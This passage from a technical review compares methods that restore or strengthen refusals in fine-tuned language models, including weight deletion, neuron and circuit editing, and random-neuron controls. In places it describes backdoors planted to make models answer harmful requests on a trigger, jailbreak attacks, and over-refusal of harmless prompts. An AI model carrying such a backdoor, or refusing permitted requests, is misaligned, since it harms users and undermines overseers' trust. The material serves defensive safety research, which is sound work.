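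The study also supports the view that fine-tuning suppresses refusals without erasing the model's information about harm. Simple classifiers trained on the damaged models' internal states could still separate harmful from harmless requests, and the stronger of the two classifiers was more than 95 percent accurate at every layer. A safer reference may therefore help mainly by pushing the model harder to refuse requests that its internal states still distinguish as harmful.

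### Antidote: deleting weights judged harmful

Unlike NLSR, which puts safe weights back, *Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) restores safety by removing harmful ones. It computes Wanda scores for the fine-tuned model on harmful requests paired with harmful answers, then sets the highest-scoring weights to zero. This takes about two minutes and needs no aligned model for comparison and no further training.

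The table shows how the result depends on the share of weights removed. Huang and colleagues aligned the model, a Llama 2 7B, and then fine-tuned it on a mix of sentiment data and harmful examples, with the harmful examples making up a fifth of the total.

| Weights removed | Unsafe replies | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 95.2% |
| 1% | 73.6% | 95.0% |
| 5% | 68.7% | 94.5% |
| 10% | 64.6% | 93.4% |
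| 15% | 58.9% | 91.1% |
| 25% | 57.0% | 80.1% |

The text gives 20 percent as the default, but the paper's main results match the 10 percent row. At that setting, nearly two-thirds of the replies were still unsafe. The baseline was also weak, since the same model gave 52.3 percent unsafe replies after fine-tuning on clean data. Relative to that baseline, Antidote undid a little over half of the damage.

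Sentiment classification is also an easy test of utility, because the model only has to choose between two labels. On GSM8K, Huang and colleagues removed 5 percent of the weights, and math accuracy fell by about a quarter, from 21.9 to 16.1 percent.

It's doubtful that the weights Antidote deletes are specifically harmful. The model often needs the same weights to write a harmful answer as to write any other, and Antidote doesn't exclude the weights that ordinary tasks need from deletion. In tests by Huang and colleagues, scoring the weights on harmful examples helped only slightly. Averaged over four levels of harmful training data, 67.4 percent of replies were unsafe with scores from harmful examples, compared with 68.5 percent with scores from benign ones. In another test, 69.3 percent were unsafe after scoring on 1,000 harmful examples, compared with 72.1 percent after ranking the weights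 by size alone, without any data.

Antidote's main claimed advantage is that it works regardless of how the fine-tuning was done. But when Huang and colleagues raised the learning rate for math training from the lowest to the highest value, unsafe replies after the repair rose from 53.5 to 68.8 percent. Without the repair, they rose from 52.8 to 79.8 percent. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes Antidote as consistently stable when the fine-tuning settings change, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

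In the *SLDR* study, Zhang and colleagues also ran Antidote on newer models. On Llama 3.1, it left 1.6 percent of replies unsafe after sentiment training, fewer than the one-shot repair did, but it lowered task accuracy by 7.7 points, about four times the one-shot repair's loss. After news training, it lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, again more than the one-shot repair did. On Mistral, Antidote left 7.1 percent of replies unsafe, less than half the one-shot repair's rate, with almost the same accuracy. Editing single weights therefore didn't reliably preserve more task accuracy than retraining the whole model on one example.

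### Combining layers and neurons

In *Fine-Grained Safety Neurons with Training-Free Continual Projection*, Han, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use both scales together in a restoration method called FGSN. They first look for layers where safety training has changed how the model separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. For each layer of the base and aligned models, they compare the average internal state on harmful prompts with the average on harmless ones. The base and aligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B diverged most between layers 10 and 15.

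They then score every neuron in every layer:

score = (sum of incoming weights) × (average activation)

They compute this score separately for harmful and harmless prompts, then keep the neurons that are among the top scorers on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones. In the chosen layers they use a looser safety cutoff, so more neurons qualify there. Positive and negative weights cancel in the score's sum, so a neuron with incoming weights of 2 and −2 scores zero however active it is.

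Finally, they apply a projection like Safe LoRA's to the fine-tuning update, but only at the selected neurons, where the projection probably removes nearly all of the update.

The results below are for a Llama 3 8B model fine-tuned on Alpaca. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of answers to 100 harmful prompts on a scale from 1 to 10. The win rate compares the repaired model's ordinary answers with those of the fine-tuned model, so 50 percent means they are equally good.

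| Method | Parameters edited | Harmfulness | Replies without a refusal phrase | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no repair | 0% | 2.94 | 55% | n/a |
| Safe LoRA | 10.0% | 1.55 | 30% | 47.4% |
| Wanda selection | 6.8% | 1.79 | 30% | 54.2% |
| FGSN | 5.4% | 1.02 | 14% | 54.6% |

Narrower targeting appears to have worked better here, since FGSN made the smallest edit and restored the most safety. On Qwen2.5 7B, its lead over the Wanda selection was small, with a harmfulness score of 1.37 compared with 1.51. After math training on Llama 3, FGSN reduced harmfulness from 3.95 to 1.94 and accuracy from 54.2 to 53.2 percent, but 45 percent of replies still contained no refusal phrase.

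Han and colleagues also applied the looser cutoff to other groups of layers. Shallower and deeper groups both gave worse results than layers 10 to 15. This supports the layer analysis, but with only 100 test prompts, small differences between groups could be noise.

They then extended the repair one type of harm at a time, editing only neurons that earlier rounds had not touched. Each round needed fewer new neurons, and the last, for terrorism, changed about 0.7 percent of the parameters. The two safety measures sometimes gave conflicting results. After the first, general round, GPT-4o's rating for replies about self-harm barely changed, from 1.56 to 1.58, while the share without a refusal phrase rose from 66 to 84 percent. Some of those replies may have safely offered help instead of refusing, which a search for refusal phrases would miss.

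### Training only the selected neurons

The methods so far copy, delete or project weights. Zhao and colleagues' SN-Tune instead uses ordinary training on refusals, with everything except the safety neurons frozen. They applied it to models that had not lost any safety, so this is strengthening rather than restoration. They trained for a single pass over 50 refusals, which took a few minutes.

SN-Tune reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak from 65.5 to 2.0 percent for Llama 3 8B Instruct, from 70.8 to 4.5 percent for Mistral 7B, and from 93.5 to 3.0 percent for Vicuna 13B. MMLU scores rose by one to two points. SN-Tune also taught base models to refuse, reducing their average ASR from nearly 100 percent to between 5.3 and 13.8 percent.

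These are large gains from training about half a percent of the parameters. Zhao and colleagues compared SN-Tune mainly with circuit breakers, a method that trains a model to interrupt its own harmful outputs, rather than with training every weight on the same 50 refusals. The one-shot repair gets strong results from a single refusal without any localization, so the short training on refusals may explain much of SN-Tune's success.

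Training only the selected 0.5 percent of the model could still damage its general ability. With ten passes instead of one, the base Llama 2's attack success rate fell to zero, but so did its score for general ability. With three passes, that score was only 6.8 even at the lowest learning rate, compared with 29.8 before training. Damage this large means the selected neurons matter for much more than refusing. A variant called RSN-Tune leaves out the neurons that the model also relies on for ordinary text. This is meant to make safety last longer under later fine-tuning.

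Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) also use selective training for restoration in *NeST*. They train a simple classifier on each layer's activations to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and select the MLP neurons that push it most strongly toward "harmful". They group neurons that respond to similar prompts and train one shared update for each group. The training data pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers, which should discourage over-refusal.

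When used to strengthen the safety of text models, NeST reduced the average jailbreak success rate from 44.5 to 1.1 percent while training only 400,000 parameters. To restore safety in ten fine-tuned variants, Behrouzi and colleagues reused the neurons they had identified in the original model, and the attack success rate fell from 53.8 to 0.8 percent. Full fine-tuning made the original models about equally robust, so NeST's advantage is that it trains far fewer parameters.

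Neurons that help a classifier recognize harmful prompts don't necessarily cause refusals, but the repair may not need neurons that do. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) reports that, on a small Llama model, its edit still reduced ASR substantially when classifier-selected neurons replaced the usual ones. Both selection methods may find the important neurons, or the edit may work with many different sets.

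### Aligned models and thresholds

A method that copies from an aligned model is of no use to someone who doesn't have one.

| Method | Needs an intact aligned model? | Main settings |
|---|---|---|
| NLSR | Yes, and an earlier version from its safety training | Share of weights selected, share of layers repaired, β |
| Antidote | No, but needs harmful questions and answers | Share of weights removed |
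| FGSN | Yes, and the base model | Safety and utility cutoffs, choice of layers |
| NeST | Yes, to find the neurons | Cutoff for the classifier's weights, number of groups |
| SN-Tune | It edits the intact model itself | ε, number of training passes |
| Activation patching | Yes, at every token | Number of neurons |

NLSR has the most demanding requirement because it needs the version of the model from between supervised and preference training. A company that downloads a fine-tuned model can often find the original chat model and its base, but the developer may never have published that intermediate version. Antidote restores less safety, but it has an advantage in this situation because it needs no reference model.

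Settings that work for one model may fail on another. At the same similarity threshold of 0.2, Yi and colleagues found that a model aligned with ORPO had less than a fifth as many "broken" layers as one aligned with KTO, another form of preference training. NLSR therefore ranks the layers instead of using a fixed threshold, but someone still has to decide how many weights to select. When Yi and colleagues selected fewer weights, unsafe replies increased and task accuracy improved. Updating the selected weights only in layers 8 to 11 reduced harmful replies more than updating those in any other group of layers, but it also substantially lowered accuracy on news topics.

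Antidote's setting, the share of weights it removes, is the riskiest of those with published numbers. Raising it from 15 to 25 percent made replies only 1.9 points safer and lowered accuracy by 11 points. A developer who tuned it on attack success rate alone would choose 25 percent. Neither Antidote nor NLSR reports over-refusal results, so a developer would also have to check whether the chosen setting makes the model refuse harmless requests.

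## Repairing attention heads and circuits

Scoring neurons one at a time can miss parts of a model that matter only in combination. Research on circuits looks for sets of attention heads and neurons that produce refusals together. Four studies from 2026 find such sets, or something close to them, and edit only the weights inside. After the edits, the models refuse harmful requests more often. But the only damaged models in these studies had planted backdoors, so there is little direct evidence that repairing a circuit restores lost refusals.

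### Necessary, sufficient and complete

Suppose a model refuses whenever either of two neurons, A or B, is active. Removing only one changes nothing because the other still triggers refusal. A method that removes one neuron at a time therefore gives both a score of zero and leaves them off its ranked list, although removing both would end the refusals.

Researchers can test a whole circuit in three ways:

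- It is necessary if the behavior disappears when they switch the circuit off and leave the rest of the model running.
- It is sufficient if the behavior survives when they switch off everything else.
- It is complete if it contains every part that contributes, including backup components that matter only when others fail.

In the example, A alone is sufficient but not necessary, and A and B together pass all three tests. By contrast, if a model needs one neuron to recognize harm and another to produce the refusal, each neuron is necessary but neither is sufficient alone.

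Researchers usually switch parts off by setting their output to zero, an input the rest of the model never received in training. That disruption may cause some of the resulting change, so a removal test needs a control that removes the same number of randomly chosen parts.

### Learned on/off switches

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, give every attention head and neuron a switch and train the switches while the model's weights stay frozen. *SafeEvo*, a later study with the same lead author, does the same for MLP neurons only. Leaving out some details, both minimize a loss of this form:

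loss = L_refuse(circuit alone) + L_comply(model without the circuit) + λ × size of the circuit

The first term is low when the circuit is sufficient for refusal, the second is low when the circuit is necessary, and the third keeps the circuit small. A switch that is either 0 or 1 has no useful gradient, so each switch has a hidden value between 0 and 1. The model runs with that value rounded, but training adjusts it as if it had not been rounded. A hidden value of 0.6 therefore counts as on, and training can still lower it to 0.4, which turns the switch off.

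In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit that passed SafeSeek's sufficiency test contained 0.32 percent of the heads, or about three out of 1,024, and 1.38 percent of the neurons. With everything else turned off, ASR was zero on requests like those used to find the circuit and on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents. The full model's rates were 0.8 and 7.9 percent. In Qwen3 8B, the circuit contained 9.1 percent of the neurons.

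An ASR of zero is weak evidence here, because a model with about 99 percent of its parts switched off may be unable to write a useful answer. Yu, Fu and colleagues ran into this problem in another experiment, where a version of the method without the rounding trick also reached an ASR of zero, but math accuracy fell to zero too. They don't report how the refusal circuit answers harmless requests, so it may refuse everything.

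The necessity test used a different circuit, with 3.03 percent of the heads and 0.79 percent of the neurons. Removing it raised ASR from 0.8 to 96.9 percent and lowered MMLU from 69.7 to 64.2. Refusals fell sharply and knowledge moderately, but the study did not remove random components for comparison. Because the two tests used different circuits, no single circuit passed both.

#### Training only the circuit

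Yu, Fu and colleagues edit a model by training a circuit's weights in the usual way and freezing all the others. They tested whether this preserves refusals during training on helpfulness data. After ordinary LoRA training, Llama's share of harmless replies to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 94.5 to 89.8 percent, compared with a fall to 93.8 percent with their method. But the paper's abstract describes excluding the circuit from this training, while its method section describes training only the circuit, so it's hard to tell what preserved the refusals. If they did train only the circuit, changing so few weights might have been enough by itself.

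The experiment closest to restoration involves backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Yu, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to answer harmful requests whenever a trigger appeared, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 90.6 percent. Switching off 0.13 percent of the neurons lowered the ASR to 5.5 percent, while math accuracy fell only from 72.6 to 70.9 percent. They also removed a backdoor by training only its circuit on clean data, which left 98 percent of the parameters unchanged. This lowered the ASR from 100 percent to zero, as did LoRA.

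These are real repairs, but a backdoor is unusually easy to repair. Fine-tuning has added a mechanism that depends on a trigger, and the researchers could run the same prompt with and without that trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals without using a trigger, and it may not add any mechanism that could be removed.

### A refusal circuit before safety training

In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for refusal circuits in models that had not had safety training. Such models already refuse some harmful requests. On a test of 50 prompts, Llama 3 8B refused 48 percent, Qwen2.5 7B 35 percent and Mistral 7B 16 percent. In each model they found a set of MLP neurons, less than 1 percent of the total. When the model ran with only these MLP neurons, it refused every prompt. The Mistral model was an instruction-tuned version, so only the Llama and Qwen results support the claim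 about models without safety training.

A circuit that refuses 100 percent of requests isn't a faithful copy of a model that refuses 16 percent. Setting the switches is a form of training, and with about a million neurons to choose from, it may put together a network that refuses using neurons the full model doesn't use for refusal. Here too, the study doesn't test the isolated circuit on harmless requests.

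The removal test is better evidence, because it has a matched control. Yu, Huang and colleagues removed either the circuit or a random set with the same number of neurons in every matrix, and measured ASR on HarmBench:

| Model | Intact | Circuit removed | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 48.4% | 91.2% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.7% | 88.7% | 64.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.1% | 88.1% | 35.2% |

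In Llama and Mistral, removing the circuit made the model much less safe, while removing random neurons did not. In Qwen, removing random neurons reduced safety more than half as much as removing the circuit did, so much of the effect there may be general disruption. The comparison used only one random set of neurons per model, and another set might give a different result.

#### Restricting LoRA to the circuit

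The study then used these circuits to teach the models to refuse. It restricts a LoRA update with a mask M:

W′ = W + MBA

M is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron in the circuit and a 0 for every other neuron. A neuron here is one row of a weight matrix, so only the rows in the circuit change.

The next table shows the results of training on refusals. Each cell gives ASR on HarmBench, then the share of safe XSTest prompts the model refused. SN-Tune is the neuron-training method from the previous section.

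| Weights trained | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% / 0.8% | 34.0% / 5.2% | 39.6% / 0.8% |
| LoRA on every matrix | 17.0% / 18.8% | 0.6% / 28.4% | 0.6% / 7.6% |
| SN-Tune | 0.0% / 86.4% | 4.4% / 42.0% | 5.0% / 25.6% |
| Random neurons | 18.9% / 2.8% | 20.8% / 5.6% | 9.4% / 5.2% |
| Refusal circuit | 5.7% / 1.6% | 6.9% / 6.8% | 2.5% / 5.6% |

The circuit gives the best overall balance. SN-Tune's over-refusal is striking, but Yu, Huang and colleagues trained it for 16 passes, far longer than its designers' single pass over 50 refusals.

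Over-refusal was about as low after training random neurons as after training the circuit, so the advantage over LoRA here seems to come from changing fewer weights, wherever they are. Location did matter for ASR. Over four training runs, ASR averaged 5.5 percent with the circuit and 20.3 percent with random neurons in Llama, 11.3 and 19.8 percent in Qwen, and 5.4 and 12.6 percent in Mistral. These gaps are too large to be chance, but training random neurons still achieved between 62 and 79 percent of the circuit's improvement in ASR.

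With DPO instead of ordinary training, the circuit's advantage over random neurons was less consistent. Training random neurons barely helped Mistral, leaving ASR at 37.7 percent, compared with 7.6 percent for the circuit. In Qwen, both reduced ASR to zero, but the circuit version refused 17.6 percent of the safe XSTest prompts, compared with 8.0 percent for the random version.

The circuit edit avoids false refusals partly by refusing less often whenever the wording is ambiguous. On XSTest's harmful prompts, which resemble its safe ones, the circuit-trained Llama's ASR was 62.0 percent, barely below the 64.5 percent before training, while LoRA lowered it to 50.5 percent. The other two models showed the same pattern after ordinary training on refusals.

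None of these models had lost its safety. Yu, Huang and colleagues added refusals to models that rarely refused, which this report calls strengthening.

### Attribution along connections

A different approach traces how signals travel through the model. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, run each harmful prompt twice, once followed by the opening of a refusal and once by the opening of a compliant answer. In principle, they could replace the signal on one connection in the refusing run with its value from the complying run, then see how much the next-word probabilities change. Doing this for every connection would take far too many runs, so they use an estimate called EAP-IG:

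score = (signal when refusing − signal when complying) × average gradient between the two

Suppose a connection carries 3 in the refusing run and 1 in the complying run, and the gradient at three points between them is 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. The average gradient is 0.4, and multiplying it by the difference of 2 gives a score of 0.8. The method averages over several points because a single gradient taken at the refusing end might give a score of only 0.2.

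Kasliwal and colleagues score only the signals leaving each MLP and keep the output channels in the top 15 or 20 percent. The MLP output matrices hold about 23 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's weights, so the selected channels hold less than 5 percent of the model's weights. That could still be about 376 million weights, more than one and a half layers contain.

The selection is closer to a ranked list than to a circuit, as the researchers call it. They select each channel by its individual score and never run the selected channels alone or switch them off, so they haven't tested whether the set is sufficient, necessary or complete.

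The weight update resembles RESTA's safety vector. They train one copy of the model on refusals and another on compliant openings, let only the selected weights change, and add the difference to the original:

θ′ = θ + α(θ_refusing − θ_complying)

On requests about crime, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate from 42.2 to 83.6 percent, while refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 1.2 to 2.6 percent. Editing the MLP output matrices without a mask raised the refusal rate on crime requests to 86.0 percent, but the model also refused 15.4 percent of harmless prompts.

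That is the most favorable example for Llama. The table below averages the published results over all five categories: crime, hate, sexual content, health advice, and legal advice. Each cell gives the share of harmful prompts refused, then the share of harmless prompts refused.

| Weights edited | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% / 1.2% | 22.6% / 0.4% |
| All MLP output weights | 65.0% / 8.3% | 65.9% / 5.2% |
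| Lowest-scoring channels | 44.7% / 1.3% | 65.4% / 8.2% |
| Highest-scoring channels | 65.0% / 5.6% | 69.0% / 5.6% |

The third row is a strong control because it uses the channels that should matter least, with the same training and strength. In Llama, these channels produced about half of the gain in refusals of harmful requests, so the selection clearly helped. In Gemma, they produced 92 percent of the gain but also caused more false refusals.

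The masked and unmasked edits differed in more than the mask, although Kasliwal and colleagues attribute the difference in results to the mask alone. The unmasked edit used LoRA, 25 training passes instead of eight, and more examples. They also chose the masked edit's strength with a cap on false refusals, but tuned the unmasked edit to match the masked edit's rate of refusing harmful requests.

Another baseline applies the same weight arithmetic to every matrix in Gemma. At a strength of 1.5, which the study uses for its main comparison, the edited model refused up to 40 percent of harmless prompts. At 1.0, it refused 64.8 percent of harmful prompts and 2.8 percent of harmless ones on average. That is nearly as many harmful prompts as the circuit-edited model refused and half as many harmless ones, so choosing the right strength seems to matter at least as much here as choosing a narrow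 target.

Training with LoRA on every matrix, using about 700 refusals and no helpful answers, did much worse. The six models refused 93 to 100 percent of harmful prompts but also 18.6 to 99.2 percent of harmless ones. This suggests that whole-model repairs can make models refuse too much, though this approach involved far more training than the one-shot method.

Edits for one category also affect others. The crime edit to Llama raised refusals of prompts in a legal category on another benchmark from 65 to 100 percent. The edit mostly spares ordinary requests, but a developer couldn't use it to block only one topic.

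Both models mostly kept their general abilities. Their MMLU scores stayed within 1.5 points of the originals, though Llama's score for following precise instructions fell by up to 8.5 points. Kasliwal and colleagues ran each experiment only once. All six models were intact chat models, so this too is evidence about strengthening safety rather than restoring it.

### Turning up an existing circuit

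Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, describe a circuit with three stages and strengthen it without training. They use 51 pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as requests to make a bomb and to make a model. Detection heads are the heads that pay more attention to the changed word when it is harmful. A head that gives 0.30 of its attention to "bomb" and 0.05 to "model" scores 0.25. Refusal heads and safety neurons are the heads and neurons that write most strongly along a refusal direction, computed from the difference between the model's states when it refuses and when it helps.

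To check that the stages are connected, they swapped only the detection heads' output between the harmful and harmless runs and measured the response of the refusal heads. In five of six models, putting the harmless output into the harmful run closed 20 to 35 percent of the gap between the runs, and the reverse swap closed 39 to 71 percent. The detection heads feed the refusal heads, but other routes must carry part of the signal. In Llama 3 8B the figures were only 0.7 and 18.2 percent, so the three-stage description fits that model poorly.

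The edit doubles the output weights of the top 3 percent of detection and refusal heads and, in some models, multiplies those of the top 1 percent of safety neurons by 1.5. Against GCG jailbreaks optimized for the edited models, the average share of safe replies rose from 43 to about 70 percent. Llama 3 improved from 77 to 98 percent, but Guanaco, an older model with weak refusals, improved only from 10 to 18 percent.

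The edit reduced usefulness more than the paper's summary suggests. Refusals of harmless prompts that sound harmful rose in five of the six models, for example from 31.6 to 48.3 percent in Mistral and from 18.8 to 28.0 percent in Qwen2.5. Chu and colleagues call these increases modest. MMLU scores fell by about three points in most models, and Qwen2.5's score on a test of physical common sense fell by almost eight.

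Strengthening more of the circuit does not always help. In Llama 3, amplifying both kinds of heads raised the share of safe replies under ADV-LLM, a stronger jailbreak, from 14 to 89 percent, but amplifying the safety neurons as well lowered it to 27 percent. Some larger multipliers left models less safe than before the edit, probably because they disrupted the rest of the computation.

The experiments don't include a model that had lost its refusals. Guanaco comes closest, and its share of safe replies to plain harmful requests rose from 64 to 88 percent. But it was fine-tuned from a base model and had little safety training to lose. Chu and colleagues also caution that they located the circuit in a fixed snapshot of each model, and that it may change under further training. This is a serious limitation for restoration, because a damaged model has already had further training.

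### Is a sufficient circuit the best place to repair?

Repairing a circuit may not be the best way to restore refusals, even if the circuit is enough to produce them. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request when its total refusal score is above zero. The circuit contributes 3 and everything else contributes −1, so the total is 2. Fine-tuning leaves the circuit unchanged but changes the rest to −5, so the total becomes −2. The circuit would still pass a sufficiency test, because on its own it still gives 3. Resetting its weights would do nothing, since they never changed. Doubling its output would restore refusal, because 6 − 5 = 1, but like SPECTRA, this would compensate for damage elsewhere.

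Something like this may happen in real models, which would fit Guo and colleagues' finding that damaged models still raise the scores of refusal words but raise those of compliant words more. *SafeSeek* and *SafeEvo* test sufficiency with most of the competing parts switched off, so their tests can't detect this kind of damage. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) makes the related point that in fine-tuned models, refusal rates alone don't show whether copying internal states from the clean model would restore refusals.

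More than one circuit can also be sufficient for refusal. When Yu, Huang and colleagues repeated their search on the same model, the circuits they found all produced refusals but had an average overlap of only 0.26. Showing that a circuit is sufficient therefore doesn't show that it is the best target. Some sufficient circuits may share more neurons with ordinary tasks than others, and a sufficiency test doesn't measure this.

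Showing that a refusal circuit is the best place to repair a model requires comparing it with alternatives. The controls in *SafeEvo* would suit such a test well. Researchers could weaken a chat model's safety with ordinary fine-tuning, then use the same few refusals to train three copies, updating the refusal circuit found in the original model in one, an equally large random set of neurons in another, and all the weights in the third. Training a fourth copy on a circuit located again after the damage would show whether the original circuit was still a useful guide.

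## Whether choosing the right location matters

Few published comparisons isolate the effect of location, which requires repairing copies of one damaged model in the same way and varying only which weights change. Most compare complete methods that also differ in their data, their training and the number of weights they change, so a better result may have nothing to do with location. The best-controlled comparisons suggest that location can strongly affect how much safety a small edit adds, and sometimes how often the model refuses harmless requests. They provide little evidence that a narrower repair preserves more of the model's performance on ordinary tasks.

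### What a fair test holds constant

The test proposed for refusal circuits would work for any location. Researchers would train the chosen weights in one copy of a damaged model and a different random set of weights in each of several other copies, with the same data and training procedure. Each random set should have as many weights in each layer as the chosen set, since the same edit can have different effects at different depths. Several random sets are better than one because a single set may be unusually good or bad.

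Testing the effect of granularity needs a different comparison, because retraining one layer and retraining fifty neurons also differ greatly in the number of weights changed. In Llama-3.1-8B, one layer contains as many weights as about 17,700 MLP neurons. A fair test could therefore retrain a whole layer in one copy of the model, 17,700 neurons spread over many layers in a second copy, and 218 million scattered single weights in a third.

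The strength of the edit also matters, so a fair comparison of two methods measures their utility at equal ASR. Suppose method A leaves an ASR of 5 percent and a task score of 80, while method B leaves an ASR of 10 percent and a task score of 84. Strengthening method B until its ASR also reaches 5 percent might lower its task score to 78, below method A's.

### Rival methods in one table

The one-shot study by Zhang, He and colleagues contains a typical comparison of complete methods. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to write database queries, which raised its attack success rate from 0 to 15.4 percent, and compared their repair with seven other methods.

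| Method | Kind of work | ASR | Query score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | n/a | 15.4% | 99.4 | 45.8 |
| Vaccine | Strengthening | 14.6% | 99.4 | 45.1 |
| BackdoorAlign | Protection | 6.9% | 91.5 | 43.2 |
| Lisa | Protection | 12.0% | 94.3 | 44.6 |
| ConstrainedSFT | Protection | 3.3% | 98.5 | 45.3 |
| STAR-DSS | Protection | 0.0% | 99.0 | 45.7 |
| Antidote | Restoration | 10.8% | 92.5 | 44.1 |
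| DirectionAlign | Restoration | 2.1% | 96.8 | 44.9 |
| One-shot repair | Restoration | 0.0% | 99.4 | 45.8 |

Of the three restoration methods, Antidote is the most fine-grained because it deletes individual weights. It restored the least safety and lost the most task performance, almost seven points. DirectionAlign, which resets some of the fine-tuned weights to their original values, did better on both. The one-shot repair can change every weight, and it returned the attack success rate to zero without lowering the query score.

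So a finer unit isn't enough to protect utility. Location may still matter, but the methods differ in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate its effect. Antidote sets weights to zero, DirectionAlign copies old values back, and the one-shot repair trains new ones. They also use different data and change different numbers of weights. Setting an equal number of random weights to zero would show whether Antidote's scores choose weights better than chance, and limiting the one-shot repair to the weights Antidote selects would show whether those are good weights to train.

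The protection and strengthening methods are even harder to compare with the repairs, since they act before or during the fine-tuning. STAR-DSS, which adjusts the training signal token by token, almost matched the one-shot repair but added about two and a half GPU hours, compared with about a minute for the repair. The study didn't test any of these methods for over-refusal.

### Training chosen neurons and random neurons

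Two 2026 studies each trained a chosen set of neurons and a random set of the same size. Both started with models whose safety was intact, so their results are about strengthening safety, not restoring it.

*ACTR* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-12B, which write out their reasoning before they answer. When a harmful request comes in a language such as Nepali or Bengali, these models sometimes write in their reasoning that the request is harmful but still give an unsafe answer. On one set of harmful requests, Qwen3 did this 14 percent of the time in Nepali and never in English.

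To find neurons that carry the warning from the reasoning into the answer, the researchers switched off individual rows and columns of the attention matrices and measured how much the model's internal state changed while it wrote its answer. They listed the 3 percent with the largest effect when reasoning was turned on, then dropped from the list any that were also in the top 3 percent when reasoning was turned off. They trained only the neurons left on the list, using reinforcement learning that rewarded the model whenever its answer agreed with its own reasoning, whether or not the answer was safe.

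The random set had the same number of neurons and the same training. Each cell below gives the average attack success rate (ASR) on MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful requests, followed by the share of safe XSTest prompts the model refused.

| Neurons trained | Qwen3-8B | Gemma4-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% / 4.4% | 7.9% / 4.8% |
| Random | 1.9% / 52.0% | 1.9% / 46.8% |
| Chosen | 1.6% / 6.4% | 1.7% / 4.8% |

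The choice of neurons made little difference to the attack success rate. On MultiJail and a second set of harmful requests, training random neurons achieved 86 to 98 percent of the improvement that came from training the selected ones. But the models with randomly chosen neurons also refused about half of the harmless prompts after training, which would make them useless for many purposes.

The reward may explain this. The training prompts were all jailbreak requests, so a model that decided in its reasoning to refuse, and then refused, earned the reward every time. Only a general penalty for drifting from the original model discouraged it from refusing every prompt. Training random neurons may have led the models to this shortcut, while training the chosen ones mostly avoided it.

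It's hard to know how far the result generalizes. In *SafeEvo*, where the training data were ordinary refusals, random neurons caused about as few false refusals as the refusal circuit did. The control in *ACTR* compares a good location only with a random one. *ACTR* has no version that trains the whole model for the same reward, so it can't show that a narrow edit is better than a broad one.

The study also tested how much safe answers depend on the chosen neurons. Switching them off in Gemma raised the attack success rate (ASR) on MultiJail from 7.9 to 51.8 percent, while switching off random neurons raised it only to 9.4 percent. Safety clearly depended on the chosen neurons, yet training random ones reduced ASR almost as much as training the chosen ones. A removal test can therefore find neurons that matter a great deal for safety without showing that training them will lower ASR more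 than training others would.

In *SafeNexus*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect on ASR. They studied models that accept text, images and audio. For each type of input, they listed the MLP neurons that respond strongly to harmful requests but not to harmless ones, then kept only the neurons on all three lists. They then trained LoRA matrices restricted to those neurons. The table gives ASR on two sets of harmful requests, Omni-SafetyBench and Lingua-SafetyBench.

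| Weights trained | Share of parameters trained | Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | VITA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 29.1% / 29.7% | 27.7% / 33.7% |
| All weights | 100% | 7.3% / 18.9% | 7.0% / 20.2% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 0.57% | 8.9% / 19.6% | 5.2% / 18.4% |
| Random neurons | 0.05% | 21.0% / 25.1% | 17.9% / 28.5% |
| Chosen neurons | 0.05% | 4.6% / 12.5% | 1.6% / 10.2% |

Here, training random neurons achieved only 22 to 38 percent of the improvement from training the chosen ones. Training the chosen neurons also did better than full fine-tuning. However, only the random set was the same size as the chosen set, and each kind of training may work best at a different learning rate.

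The edit's small size could be one reason location affected ASR more in this study. When training can change only 0.05 percent of the parameters, a random set may contain too few useful neurons. Comparing random and chosen sets at several sizes would test this, but neither study did so.

Training the chosen neurons didn't reduce utility. Scores on two general benchmarks rose slightly in both models, and the share of harmless prompts they refused fell only from 41.3 to 41.0 percent in Qwen and from 20.0 to 19.7 percent in VITA. However, the comparison with random neurons, LoRA and full fine-tuning covers only ASR, so models trained in those ways may have kept their utility equally well.

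### Changing the size of the edit

In *NeuronTune*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used DINM, an existing method that edits weights within one layer, to strengthen the safety of an intact Llama 3.1 8B. They limited the edit to smaller and smaller shares of that layer. The harmful requests in this test come with text designed to get past the model's refusals, so the original model refused few of them.

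| Share of the layer edited | Harmful requests refused | Ordinary Alpaca instructions refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 2% | 64.4 |
| 5% | 42.7% | 4% | 62.0 |
| 10% | 82.5% | 42% | 59.6 |
| 20% | 99.5% | 86% | 60.0 |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 0.01 |
| 100% | 100% | 98% | 0.0 |

Editing the whole layer made the model refuse almost everything and score zero on MMLU. Smaller edits caused fewer false refusals but also fewer refusals of harmful requests. The sweep can't distinguish whether the larger edits were too coarse, as Pan and colleagues take these results to show, or simply too strong, which is a simpler explanation. A gentler edit to the whole layer might have worked as well as an edit to 5 percent of it.

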